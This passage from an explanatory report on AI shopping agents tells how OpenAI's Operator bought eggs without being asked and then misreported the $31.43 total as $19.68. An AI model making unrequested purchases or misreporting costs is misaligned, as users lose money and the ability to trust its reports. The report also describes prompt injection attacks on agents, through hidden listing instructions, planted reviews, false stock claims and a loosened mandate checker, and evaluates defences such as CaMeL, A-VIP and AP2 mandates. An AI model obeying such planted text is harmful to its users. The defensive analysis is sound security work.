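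Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that users may confirm warnings blindly. Blind confirmation is a serious problem for purchases, because people in Yan's experiment often approved extras they hadn't requested. The rule also treats everything in a session the same way, even though a stranger may have influenced only one value.

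### One model plans and another reads

A more precise approach uses separate models for planning and reading. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023, and researchers at Google DeepMind developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

The planner is a model that receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The reader is a second model, which processes emails and web pages but has no tools. It can only return an answer in a fixed form, such as a number or an email address. The third part, the interpreter, is ordinary software that runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may see it. A value computed from another inherits its label. Before each action, the interpreter applies a policy, a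 rule somebody wrote in advance, and allows or refuses the action.

For the birthday present, the planner might write this simplified program:

```
address  = address_book("sister")
emails   = search_email(sender="sister")
tastes   = reader("List her interests", emails)
listings = search_shops(tastes)
item     = reader("Pick the best match under $50", listings)
buy(item, deliver_to=address, maximum=55)
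```

The planner finishes all six lines before the assistant opens an email or a listing. Suppose one listing contains a hidden instruction to buy three gift cards and send them to a stranger. The reader may follow the instruction, but it can only return an item for line five. No line buys gift cards, and the planner never receives the instruction, so the instruction can't make it add one. The delivery address comes from the user's address book, which the listing can't change.

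Now suppose the sister has moved, and the planner has the reader find her new address in an email. A stranger writing in her name could supply a false one, and the program would follow the right steps but send the present to the wrong place. The DeepMind researchers identified this weakness in Willison's original design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates a similar one in a formal model. Outside text can't add an action to the plan, but without labels the reader can copy private notes into a message that the plan then sends. CaMeL's labels address this by showing the interpreter that the new address came from an email, so the policy can block it or require the user's approval.

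The protection depends on a sensible policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one for transfers, under which the assistant never sends money if outside text influenced the recipient or the amount. The domain renewal can meet this condition because the user knows the registrar and the price, but buying the sister's present can't, because the price always comes from a shop's page. For the present, the policy has to allow the shop's price up to a maximum set by the user. It also has to let the assistant send a few of the sister's interests to shops as search terms, which a strict privacy rule would forbid.

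CaMeLoT checks a program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and looks for any that would break a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planner, which uses it to make a new plan before the assistant reaches the checkout.

### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) reported that the original CaMeL system completed 67% of the tasks. They attributed many of the failures to a policy that treated all outside text as equally risky. They proposed light checks for reading a calendar and the strictest checks for sending money, including approval by more than one method.

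Later tests confirmed the protection but showed a larger loss of performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their setup, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also report, in *The LLMbda Calculus*, that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on the banking tasks.

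CaMeL lowers task completion less when the planning model is stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so adding payment rules could lower completion further.

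In a separate test with 949 attacked runs per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Fable 5 fell from 1.5% to zero, and no attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. With current models, the main reason to separate planning from reading is therefore to protect against attacks nobody has tried yet.

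The few attacks that still succeeded all happened when one agent handed work to another. The first agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions, and the second agent's planner treated that text as the user's wishes. The same error could occur when an assistant passes a shop's product description to a separate checkout agent. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

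The label tracking can also contain errors. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a leak when a program changes a value only if a secret condition is true, because an unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its tracking, and attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

Much of these systems' usefulness depends on letting the user make exceptions. *Flowsh* (2026) applies similar tracking to an agent's command line. The agent completed 88.2% of a set of office-style tasks when it could ask for approval, and 58.8% when the software simply blocked every violation. Asking for approval brings back the problem of careless approval, but the software can ask a better question. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a system called Prudentia distinguishes permission to trust a piece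 of data from approval of an action. The user can answer "Is this your sister's new address?" from their own knowledge, whereas they may rely on the agent's account of a purchase when asked "Approve this $52 purchase?"

### Agents that work by clicking

CaMeL suits actions with clear names and fields, such as "send this email to this address". An agent in a browser mostly clicks on points on a screen, and a policy can't distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that places an order when all it has is a pair of coordinates.

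Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to such agents. Their planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These programs averaged about 41 actions and 40 branches, compared with five actions and four branches on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the new design completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for formatting a spreadsheet, but at a checkout the agent could buy the same item five times.

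An attacker can still design a page that misleads the reader about what is on the screen, so the program takes a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. It is safer to let the agent browse by clicking but pay only through a separate function with named fields for the seller, the amount and the delivery address. Link's spend request already does part of this, since it includes the seller and the amount.

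### Limits inside the browser

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), the University of Washington study mentioned earlier, tested the agents in seven browsers in January and February 2026 to see whether they respect the separation between websites. The researchers built pages that contained content from another site, much as a news page contains an advertisement, and asked each agent about them.

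Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read the other site's content. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without agent mode did not, although Edge's agent freely read several open tabs at once. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read text in a password field that was shown on screen only as dots, so they could probably read a card's security code if a shop masked it the same way.

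Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in the first group of browsers, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Even without an injection, Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes mixed information from earlier pages into later answers, so they could present a false phone number from a fake bank site as fact. The researchers want developers to isolate the agent on each site, keep a record of where its information came from and reserve some sensitive actions for the user. They recommend that people avoid these browsers until then.

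Google had announced some protections of this kind a month earlier. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists that Chrome makes for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. The component that approves sites for these lists doesn't see web content. When the agent shops for the present, the shops would be on the second list and the user's bank on neither, so a planted comment should not be able to send the agent to the bank's site. The first version had only the second list, which may explain why Gemini still read content from other sites in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

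Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each action against the user's request. The critic sees a description of the proposed action but not the page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent must plan again, and after repeated failures the agent may return control to the user. Such a check would have had a good chance of stopping the attack on Atlas, since filling an Amazon basket has nothing to do with signing up for a newsletter. It is much less useful against a planted review, because buying a bad vase fits a request for a present. The critic can also make mistakes, and Google's descriptions give no success rates for it.

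Chrome relies on a fixed list for the most sensitive sites. For example, the agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens a banking site. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, which isn't a guarantee. Berschadski (2026) says in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome requires explicit human approval before a financial transaction, but doesn't explain how Chrome recognises one.

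A browser can also block the agent from a site entirely. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported that Claude for Chrome did this for sensitive sites such as banks, although Anthropic's user guide describes a permission request. Blocking a site prevents the user from approving access by mistake. But a list of blocked sites can't include a newly opened fake shop, so for payments it is safer to list the sellers the assistant may use.

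### Payment rules for the three errands

For the domain, the present and the train, the payment function could pay only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. **Seller:** the payment company's records identify the seller as the user's registrar, the railway or one of three shops the user has listed.
2. **Amount:** the total, including delivery and tax, is at most $22 for the domain, $55 for the present or $95 for the train.
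3. **Number of payments:** the assistant has not already submitted a payment for the same errand.
4. **Delivery:** any delivery address comes from the user's address book or from the user's own request.

If a condition fails, the function doesn't pay and shows the user the value that failed and where it came from. The user sets the lists and amounts in a place the agent can't edit. The browser profile contains no saved cards, so the agent has no other way to pay.

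A hidden instruction could make the agent order a $48 vase from one of the three shops and send it to a stranger, an attack similar to the one Zenity's researchers carried out on Amazon. A card limit would allow the purchase. It also meets the first three conditions, but it fails the fourth because the address came from a web page. The forged $20 renewal notice fails the first condition because the money would go to an unknown company.

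The rules also interrupt some legitimate purchases. If the sister emails her new address, the assistant has to ask before using it. If a payment page freezes, the assistant can't simply try again, because the first attempt may have gone through.

Depending on the provider, a virtual card can already enforce much of the first three conditions. It can't enforce the fourth, because the shop's authorisation request to the issuer doesn't include the delivery address, so the assistant's own software has to check it.

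Suppose a planted review convinces the agent that a badly made $48 vase is the best in its price range. An approved shop sells the vase and sends it to the sister's real address, so the purchase meets all four conditions.

### What separation cannot fix

The vase purchase gets through because the user asked the assistant to choose, which requires reading what other people have written. CaMeL would also allow the purchase, since the planner left line five of its program open on purpose. The rules limit the harm to a disappointing present and the $55 spent on it, but they can't check whether a review is true.

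The risk depends on how much the request leaves open. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book a particular hotel, but an attacker had planted reviews recommending a different one. The agent booked the requested hotel but repeated the recommendation when it quoted the reviews to the user. If the user had asked for "a good hotel", the agent could have booked the one the attacker recommended.

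Separation also works poorly when the user asks the assistant to follow outside instructions. If the request is "do whatever the registrar's email says", the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. The user can instead read the email and ask for a renewal at a stated price. Pasting the email into the request is risky because, as Tallam and Miller point out, CaMeL assumes the user's own message is harmless. The planner would treat a forged email pasted there as if the user had written it.

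For now, the user can narrow the choice by naming a material, a colour or a particular shop. They can also have the reader ignore reviews and compare only prices, sizes and delivery dates. That removes the easiest place to plant a false claim, but the assistant loses the honest reviews that would have warned it about the vase.

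## Signed records of what the user authorised

The payment rules for the three errands exist only in the assistant's software. If the assistant books the train for the wrong Saturday, the user can show the card issuer the conversation, but the issuer can't tell whether somebody has edited it. AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, offers better evidence through mandates, which are signed records that shops and payment companies can check before any money moves.

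A digital signature is a value that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key and that nobody has altered the document since.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2's first version dealt mainly with purchases the user approves on the spot. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases the agent makes while the user is away, and defences against the reuse of old mandates.

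Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Permitted sellers and acceptable items | The final basket, signed by the shop |
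| Payment mandate | Price range, permitted payees, total budget | Exact amount, payee and payment method |

Some mandates had different names in the first version. The intent mandate held the user's goal, which open mandates now express as conditions. The cart mandate recorded a finished basket, much as a closed checkout mandate does now. The payment mandate's name has not changed.

The two closed mandates are linked by a hash, a short code computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. The shop signs the final basket, and both mandates contain the hash of that signed basket. If an attacker attaches the payment mandate for a $50 vase to an order for a $50 gift card, the hashes don't match and the payment fails the check. The hash also protects privacy, because payment companies can confirm that a payment belongs to a basket without seeing what is in it.

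### When the user approves the final basket

Suppose the agent has found the sister's present and the user is there to approve it. The shop signs the basket, and the agent drafts both closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", AP2's term for a screen that shows the user the details and asks for consent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to run this screen. When the user approves, for example with a fingerprint, the software behind the screen signs the mandates.

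The user's wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the basket it signed, and its payment company checks that the token belongs to that basket. The shop and its payment company then each return a signed receipt recording success or an error, along with the hash of the corresponding mandate. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each company received.

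The signature may come from the user's wallet or from the company that provides the agent. In one arrangement, the wallet signs with a digital credential issued to the user by an outside party such as a bank. In another, the company signs with its own key after the user consents on its screen. The company must keep that key out of the agent's reach, but the shop and the bank still have to trust the company to report the user's consent honestly. If the user's dispute is with the company, its signature is weak evidence that the user agreed.

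AP2's specification notes that a user who is present can often use an ordinary online checkout. Mandates are therefore most useful when the user is absent.

### Booking the train while the user is away

Suppose the railway hasn't yet released its cheaper tickets, and the user doesn't want to keep checking. The assistant could draft these two open mandates, shown here in simplified form:

```
Open checkout mandate
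  permitted sellers: the railway, one ticket agency
  items:             one ticket, for either
                     Sat 12 December, 09:10 or
                     Sat 12 December, 10:10

Open payment mandate
  price range:       $60 to $95
  permitted payees:  the railway, the ticket agency
  reference:         hash of the open checkout mandate

Both mandates
  key:               the agent's public key
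  expiry:            Thu 10 December
```

The user approves the open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves. The next day the agency offers the 09:10 for $88 and signs the basket. The agent signs both closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The wallet checks the amount and the payee, and the agency checks the ticket and that it is itself a permitted seller. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the agent's key.

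The agent reveals only the conditions each check needs, so the agency doesn't have to learn that the user would also have bought from the railway. If the agency can't tell whether the basket meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

The travel date is harder to enforce. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a condition for the date of the payment but none for the date of the journey. The example instead lists two departures as items, which works only if each departure has its own product code and the agent knows the codes in advance. If the user had approved only the price and the sellers, the agent could book the wrong Saturday and every signature would still be valid. A developer can define a new condition for travel dates, but any company whose software doesn't recognise it must treat it as unmet.

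AP2 also has a rule to prevent duplicate purchases. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. If the payment page freezes, the agent has to wait for that receipt before it tries again. But the rule depends on the agent's own software, because wallets and payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but AP2 doesn't require them to. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it, which is safer than relying on the model to follow the rule.

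### How a $50 request became an $80 mandate

A valid signature shows that the user approved a mandate, but not that the mandate matches what the user wanted. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit published a list of 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2, eight of which they rated high. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own testbed and ran five demonstrations that together covered all eight.

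In the demonstration closest to a personal assistant, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and leaves it to make the purchase. A second agent is supposed to check the proposed mandates against the user's request, but a software update has loosened its instructions, so it now accepts differences that the circumstances seem to justify.

The merchant states in its terms that a $50 purchase may require authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be decided at checkout. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without a payee. The assistant's software copies the range into the open payment mandate and leaves out the list of permitted payees. The checking agent does not object. The trusted surface presents the $80 limit as a margin above the camera's expected price of $50, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, which the mandate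 allows.

The attack works only if the check is badly designed and the user accepts the explanation. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code refuse to sign a ceiling above the user's limit. They also recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. The check in code is more dependable than the screen because it doesn't rely on the user's attention.

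Two of the other demonstrations exploit information that the mandates don't protect. In one, a fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent and writes a low fraud score into a field that nobody verifies, so the payment companies skip an extra identity check. In the other, an attacker changes one character in a web address, and the agent falls back to AP2's first version, which lacks the newer defences against reused mandates. The last two involve tools or stored payment tokens that several merchants share.

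The "high" ratings need some caution. Each score averages a standard measure of severity with a measure of how much the agent's autonomy makes the threat worse, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the evidence consists of demonstrations. For manipulation of what the agent reads before signing, the calculation is

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

A high rating starts at 7.0, so slightly lower inputs would have given this threat a medium rating. Eight outside raters scored a sample of 25 threats and matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests people apply the scale consistently, but the ratings don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a real product.

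### Why a false claim leaves no trace

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) tested what a dishonest merchant could achieve by changing the text of its product listings. The paper reports success rates against AP2's sample shopping agent for purchases with the user present, with one attempt allowed per scenario.

| What the merchant's text does | Model | Scenarios | Attack success rate | Response of the A-VIP defence |
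|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | Blocks it |
| Tells the agent to alter the basket, for example by adding an item | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | Blocks it |
| Makes a false claim that favours a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | Asks the user |

The three rates come from more than one model. The sample agent specifies Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the false claims worked on that model in only 23.3% of scenarios. The 73.3% rate comes from its successor. The researchers also reworded the lookup and basket attacks over three rounds, which raised their success rates from 32% to 90% and from 14% to 56%. The 90% and 56% rates therefore reflect a merchant that keeps refining its text, and a crude first attempt would succeed less often.

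The merchant might falsely claim that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. All 17 Google models in the test failed, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 41.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5 failed only 1.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 6.5%). It checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn to resist these claims, but a more capable model isn't always safer, since two of Google's Pro models failed more than 60% of the time.

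Training against prompt injection mostly teaches a model to ignore commands in outside text. A statement about whether an item is in stock contains no command, and a shopping agent has to rely on most such statements to be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

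Louck and colleagues also tried a false claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials where they pasted the claim into the chat, but the more expensive one in all 12 where it read the same sentence on a web page. In 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim, it never recommended the more expensive product. The trials were few and the assistant only made recommendations, but a real shopping agent also gets product information from web pages.

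Suppose a shop sells vases at $34 and $48 but falsely lists the $34 one as discontinued, so the agent picks the $48 vase for the sister. The basket names a product the shop really displayed, at the displayed price, so the shop's signature is valid, the hashes match and the user's approval is genuine. The signed basket doesn't include the false claim or the cheaper vase. In a dispute, the mandate would help the shop because it proves the user authorised exactly this purchase.

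### What A-VIP blocks and what it leaves to the user

A-VIP, the defence that Louck and colleagues propose, mostly checks the transaction rather than judging whether a listing looks suspicious. To stop the lookup attack, it gives the agent a one-time token tied to the current login instead of letting the agent choose which account's payment methods to look up. A wallet that returned payment methods only for the signed-in user would also prevent the leak. The leak exposes descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers.

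To stop the basket attack, A-VIP saves a copy of each listing when the agent displays it. It then checks that every item in the basket matches a saved listing and its price, the quantity matches the request, the total adds up, and the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product. In tests, these checks caught all seven kinds of altered basket and rejected no legitimate ones.

The same checks rejected none of the 68 baskets that resulted from false claims, because those baskets contained no discrepancy. A-VIP therefore looks for the cheapest product that meets the request and asks the user to confirm anything more expensive. It flagged all 68 baskets, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product when the user had given no budget. It interrupted none of the eight such purchases when the user had given one.

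Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. That is hard to reconcile with their own rule, because if the user sets a budget of $55 for the present, the $48 vase is within it and A-VIP has no reason to ask. Elsewhere they say that a generous budget still leads to a confirmation, so it is unclear whether A-VIP would ask about the vase.

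A merchant can also avoid triggering the prompt by promoting a poor product at the same price as the cheapest one. A-VIP's prompt would be more useful if it showed the $34 vase beside the $48 one, along with the shop's claim that the cheaper vase was discontinued, because the user could then check that claim.

### Do the conditions limit the damage?

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It says the conditions in the mandates keep the worst-case financial and logical impacts of a manipulated agent "strictly bounded". In the train example, the wallet should refuse to pay more than $95, or to pay a seller the user hasn't permitted, whatever the agent has read.

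This works only if somebody fills in the conditions. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates without any conditions, and that AP2's software reports no violation when the list of conditions is empty. The sample agent for purchases when the user is absent does set a price range and a list of permitted payees.

A user who is present approves the exact basket and can refuse it, which makes the missing conditions less important. But the user can't tell from the approval screen whether a claim about stock is false. Conditions also can't prevent the lookup attack, because the agent asks for payment methods before any mandate exists. Google accepted the attack as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix, but the attack still worked when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

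They also tested what the conditions would have stopped, using more than 2,300 successful manipulations of 27 models:

- The list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to another recipient.
- A price ceiling set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices, but accepted all 597 baskets with unrequested extras, because the total hadn't changed.
- A tight ceiling rejected all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a generous one let them through.

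AP2's claim therefore holds for the amount and the recipient when the conditions are strict, but not for what the agent chooses within those conditions. A single-use card with a $95 limit and a merchant lock already restricts the amount and the seller. A mandate adds a list of acceptable items and signed evidence of what the user approved.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced a similar record, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. The company developed it with Google to work with AP2 and other protocols (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It records who authorised the agent, what they asked for and how the agent and the merchant arrived at the purchase.

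The record has up to three layers, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol. The card issuer signs a credential that links the user to a card and lasts about a year. The user signs either a specific purchase or the conditions for one. If the user is away, the agent signs the final purchase. AP2 allows a similar chain but also lets the company that provides the agent sign in place of the user. In a dispute, a card issuer should find it easier to trust a record that starts with its own signature.

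The two systems also treat time limits differently. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the user's signature is valid for about 15 minutes for an immediate purchase, and for between 24 hours and 30 days for one the agent makes alone. AP2 sets no fixed period but recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish the task. For the train, an expiry date of 10 December is safer than a 30-day authorisation, which would still be valid after the trip.

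Verifiable Intent's conditions cover the transaction, such as the goods, the amount and the payment credential. Borthwick and Msebenzi's draft proposal, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), would add conditions about the outside world, such as whether a venue is open. Neither the existing conditions nor these additions would reveal that a shop lied about the $34 vase. Louck and colleagues class Verifiable Intent as evidence for disputes, not a way to prevent a bad purchase. Fourez sees some preventive use, since a merchant can examine the record and ask for further confirmation before completing a sale.

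### How widely these records are in use

There is little public evidence that AP2 is in real use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment as of August 2026, and the sample agents in AP2's documentation use simulated payment companies. Newsroom America has reported that Gemini pays through Google Pay under AP2. If so, at least part of the protocol is in a consumer product, but that doesn't show that ordinary shops sign their baskets or that Gemini's users can get copies of their mandates.

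In March, Fourez wrote that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for agents' purchases, "in the coming months", but gave no usage figures. *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the vendor ATXP, describes a live pilot with the bank Santander that month. Even if that account is accurate, one pilot is weak evidence of everyday use.

The rules may also change, because Google and Mastercard have both contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, for review and further development. AP2's specification doesn't yet cover how long companies must keep mandates and receipts, or how anyone retrieves them for a dispute. A user who wants to rely on these records should first check whether the assistant lets them download their own copies.

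## Buying mistakes made without any attacker

An agent can waste money even when every seller is honest and nobody has planted text to mislead it. It may misunderstand the request, misread a page or choose badly among good offers. Most of these purchases pass the card issuer's checks, and a signed mandate would only prove that the user authorised them.

| Mistake | Example from the three errands | What would reveal it |
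|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, date or quantity | A train ticket for 19 December instead of 12 December | Comparing the ticket with the request |
| Overpaying | A $48 vase that another permitted shop sells for $38 | The price at a second shop |
| Accepting an early offer | Buying the first scarf under $50 | A list of the offers the agent compared |
| Being swayed by position or labels | Choosing a vase because it is in the top row | The options the agent rejected |
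| Buying something the user only wanted priced | Booking the train when the user asked for the fare | An alert from the card issuer |
| Misreporting | Reporting a total of $50 when the shop charged $56 | The shop's own receipt |

Umoh's *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you* (October 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a costly mistake in which an agent stays within its budget but books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date.

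If the agent made the same mistake with the train, the user would lose $90 on a non-refundable ticket and need another $90 for the right one. With the domain and the present, spending would reach $250, so the $200 limit would block the replacement after allowing the wrong ticket. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh that a person can still say no when an agent goes wrong. That works only if the approval screen shows the date and the user checks it.

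### How Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how a columnist asked OpenAI's Operator in February 2025 to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one grocery site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. The columnist said Operator could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it moved to Instacart, a delivery service where the columnist had a saved credit card.

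The columnist walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got a purchase alert from the credit card app. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19 and added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee. With $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for the bag, the total was $31.43. Operator announced the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

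Operator therefore made at least two mistakes. It bought when the user had asked it to search, and it reported the wrong price. It may also have overpaid, although buying from the cheaper site would also have cost at least $20. The request was not especially vague. Someone might reasonably fill a basket to find out the delivery charge, but a request to find something doesn't authorize paying for it.

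OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask the user before any purchase. The company admitted that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. This suggests that the safeguard depended on the model detecting when to ask. In AARP's later test, Operator did ask before replacing a brand of plant-based hot dogs, but one good result doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

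A $200 limit would have allowed the egg purchase, and a limit on a separate virtual card wouldn't have applied, because Instacart already had another card on file. When a user only wants a price, the safest arrangement is to pause the virtual card and use a browser profile with no saved payment methods.

### How position and labels affect the agent's choice

Buying the present is harder because many products could satisfy the request. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, measured what influences such choices. The researchers built a mock shop, ACES, that shows eight products in two rows of four. In each trial they shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Any effect of a label therefore came from the label and not from the product's quality.

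Three models made roughly 3,900 choices each. The table shows what happened to a product that the agent would otherwise have picked 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The researchers also converted these effects into prices. In their statistical model, a label adds an amount β to a product's appeal, and a higher price reduces the appeal by γ times the logarithm of the price. A seller who gets the label can then multiply the price by

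exp(β / γ)

without losing sales. For the "Overall Pick" label and Claude Sonnet 4, this is exp(1.060 / 1.623) ≈ 1.92. A $48 vase with the label would be as attractive to that model as the same vase for $25 without it. Moving from the second row to the first had an even larger effect on Sonnet 4, equivalent to a price difference of 113%, compared with 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Trusting a shop's label isn't always a mistake, because in a real shop the label may reflect good sales or few returns. The agents had no way of knowing that ACES assigned it at random. The experiment measured how much weight the agents gave the label, but not how often they bought a bad product.

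Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained. Telling an agent that price matters can therefore help users who care about it.

Honest sellers can also influence the agent through their wording. In the study, having another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features raised that product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points.

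These figures are out of date, because all three models come from 2025 or earlier and the researchers had turned off extended reasoning. A later poster by Besbes and colleagues names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and describes the same general pattern, in which the effect of a product's position differs between models, a "Sponsored" label makes the product less likely to be chosen, and the shop's endorsement makes it much more likely. MIT Media Lab also found that order, ratings, price and psychological nudges strongly affected agents' choices in more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents.

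More recent evidence suggests reasoning helps. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models, over 7,000 shopping sessions, with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, but they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. A listing's position affected their final choice mainly when they used less reasoning effort. If an assistant offers a faster mode and a more thorough one, the thorough one is probably worth the wait when choosing the present and unnecessary when paying for the domain.

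### Why agents accept the first offer

An agent also has to decide when to stop looking. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent looked for a restaurant or a contractor, asked businesses about their prices and services, received offers and paid for one. The researchers calculated the customer's benefit as

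benefit = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of the order to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. For a meal that usually costs $12, a correct order at $10 gives a benefit of $14, and an incomplete order at $8 gives a loss of $8.

When given the three best businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the list of search results grew from three to 100, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

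All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. These results suggest that the agents took the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others, though they don't measure how much money the customers lost.

By contrast, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little preference for any position in a list of three search results. ACES found strong position effects for two of those models in a grid of eight products. The two experiments differ in layout, number of options and what the agent could find out before choosing, so a bias measured in one shop may not carry over to another.

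This experiment also used only models from 2025 or earlier, but its lesson is still easy to apply. If the agent offers the user three presents to choose from, they should come from at least two shops and be listed with their full prices.

### What happens when the agent knows the budget

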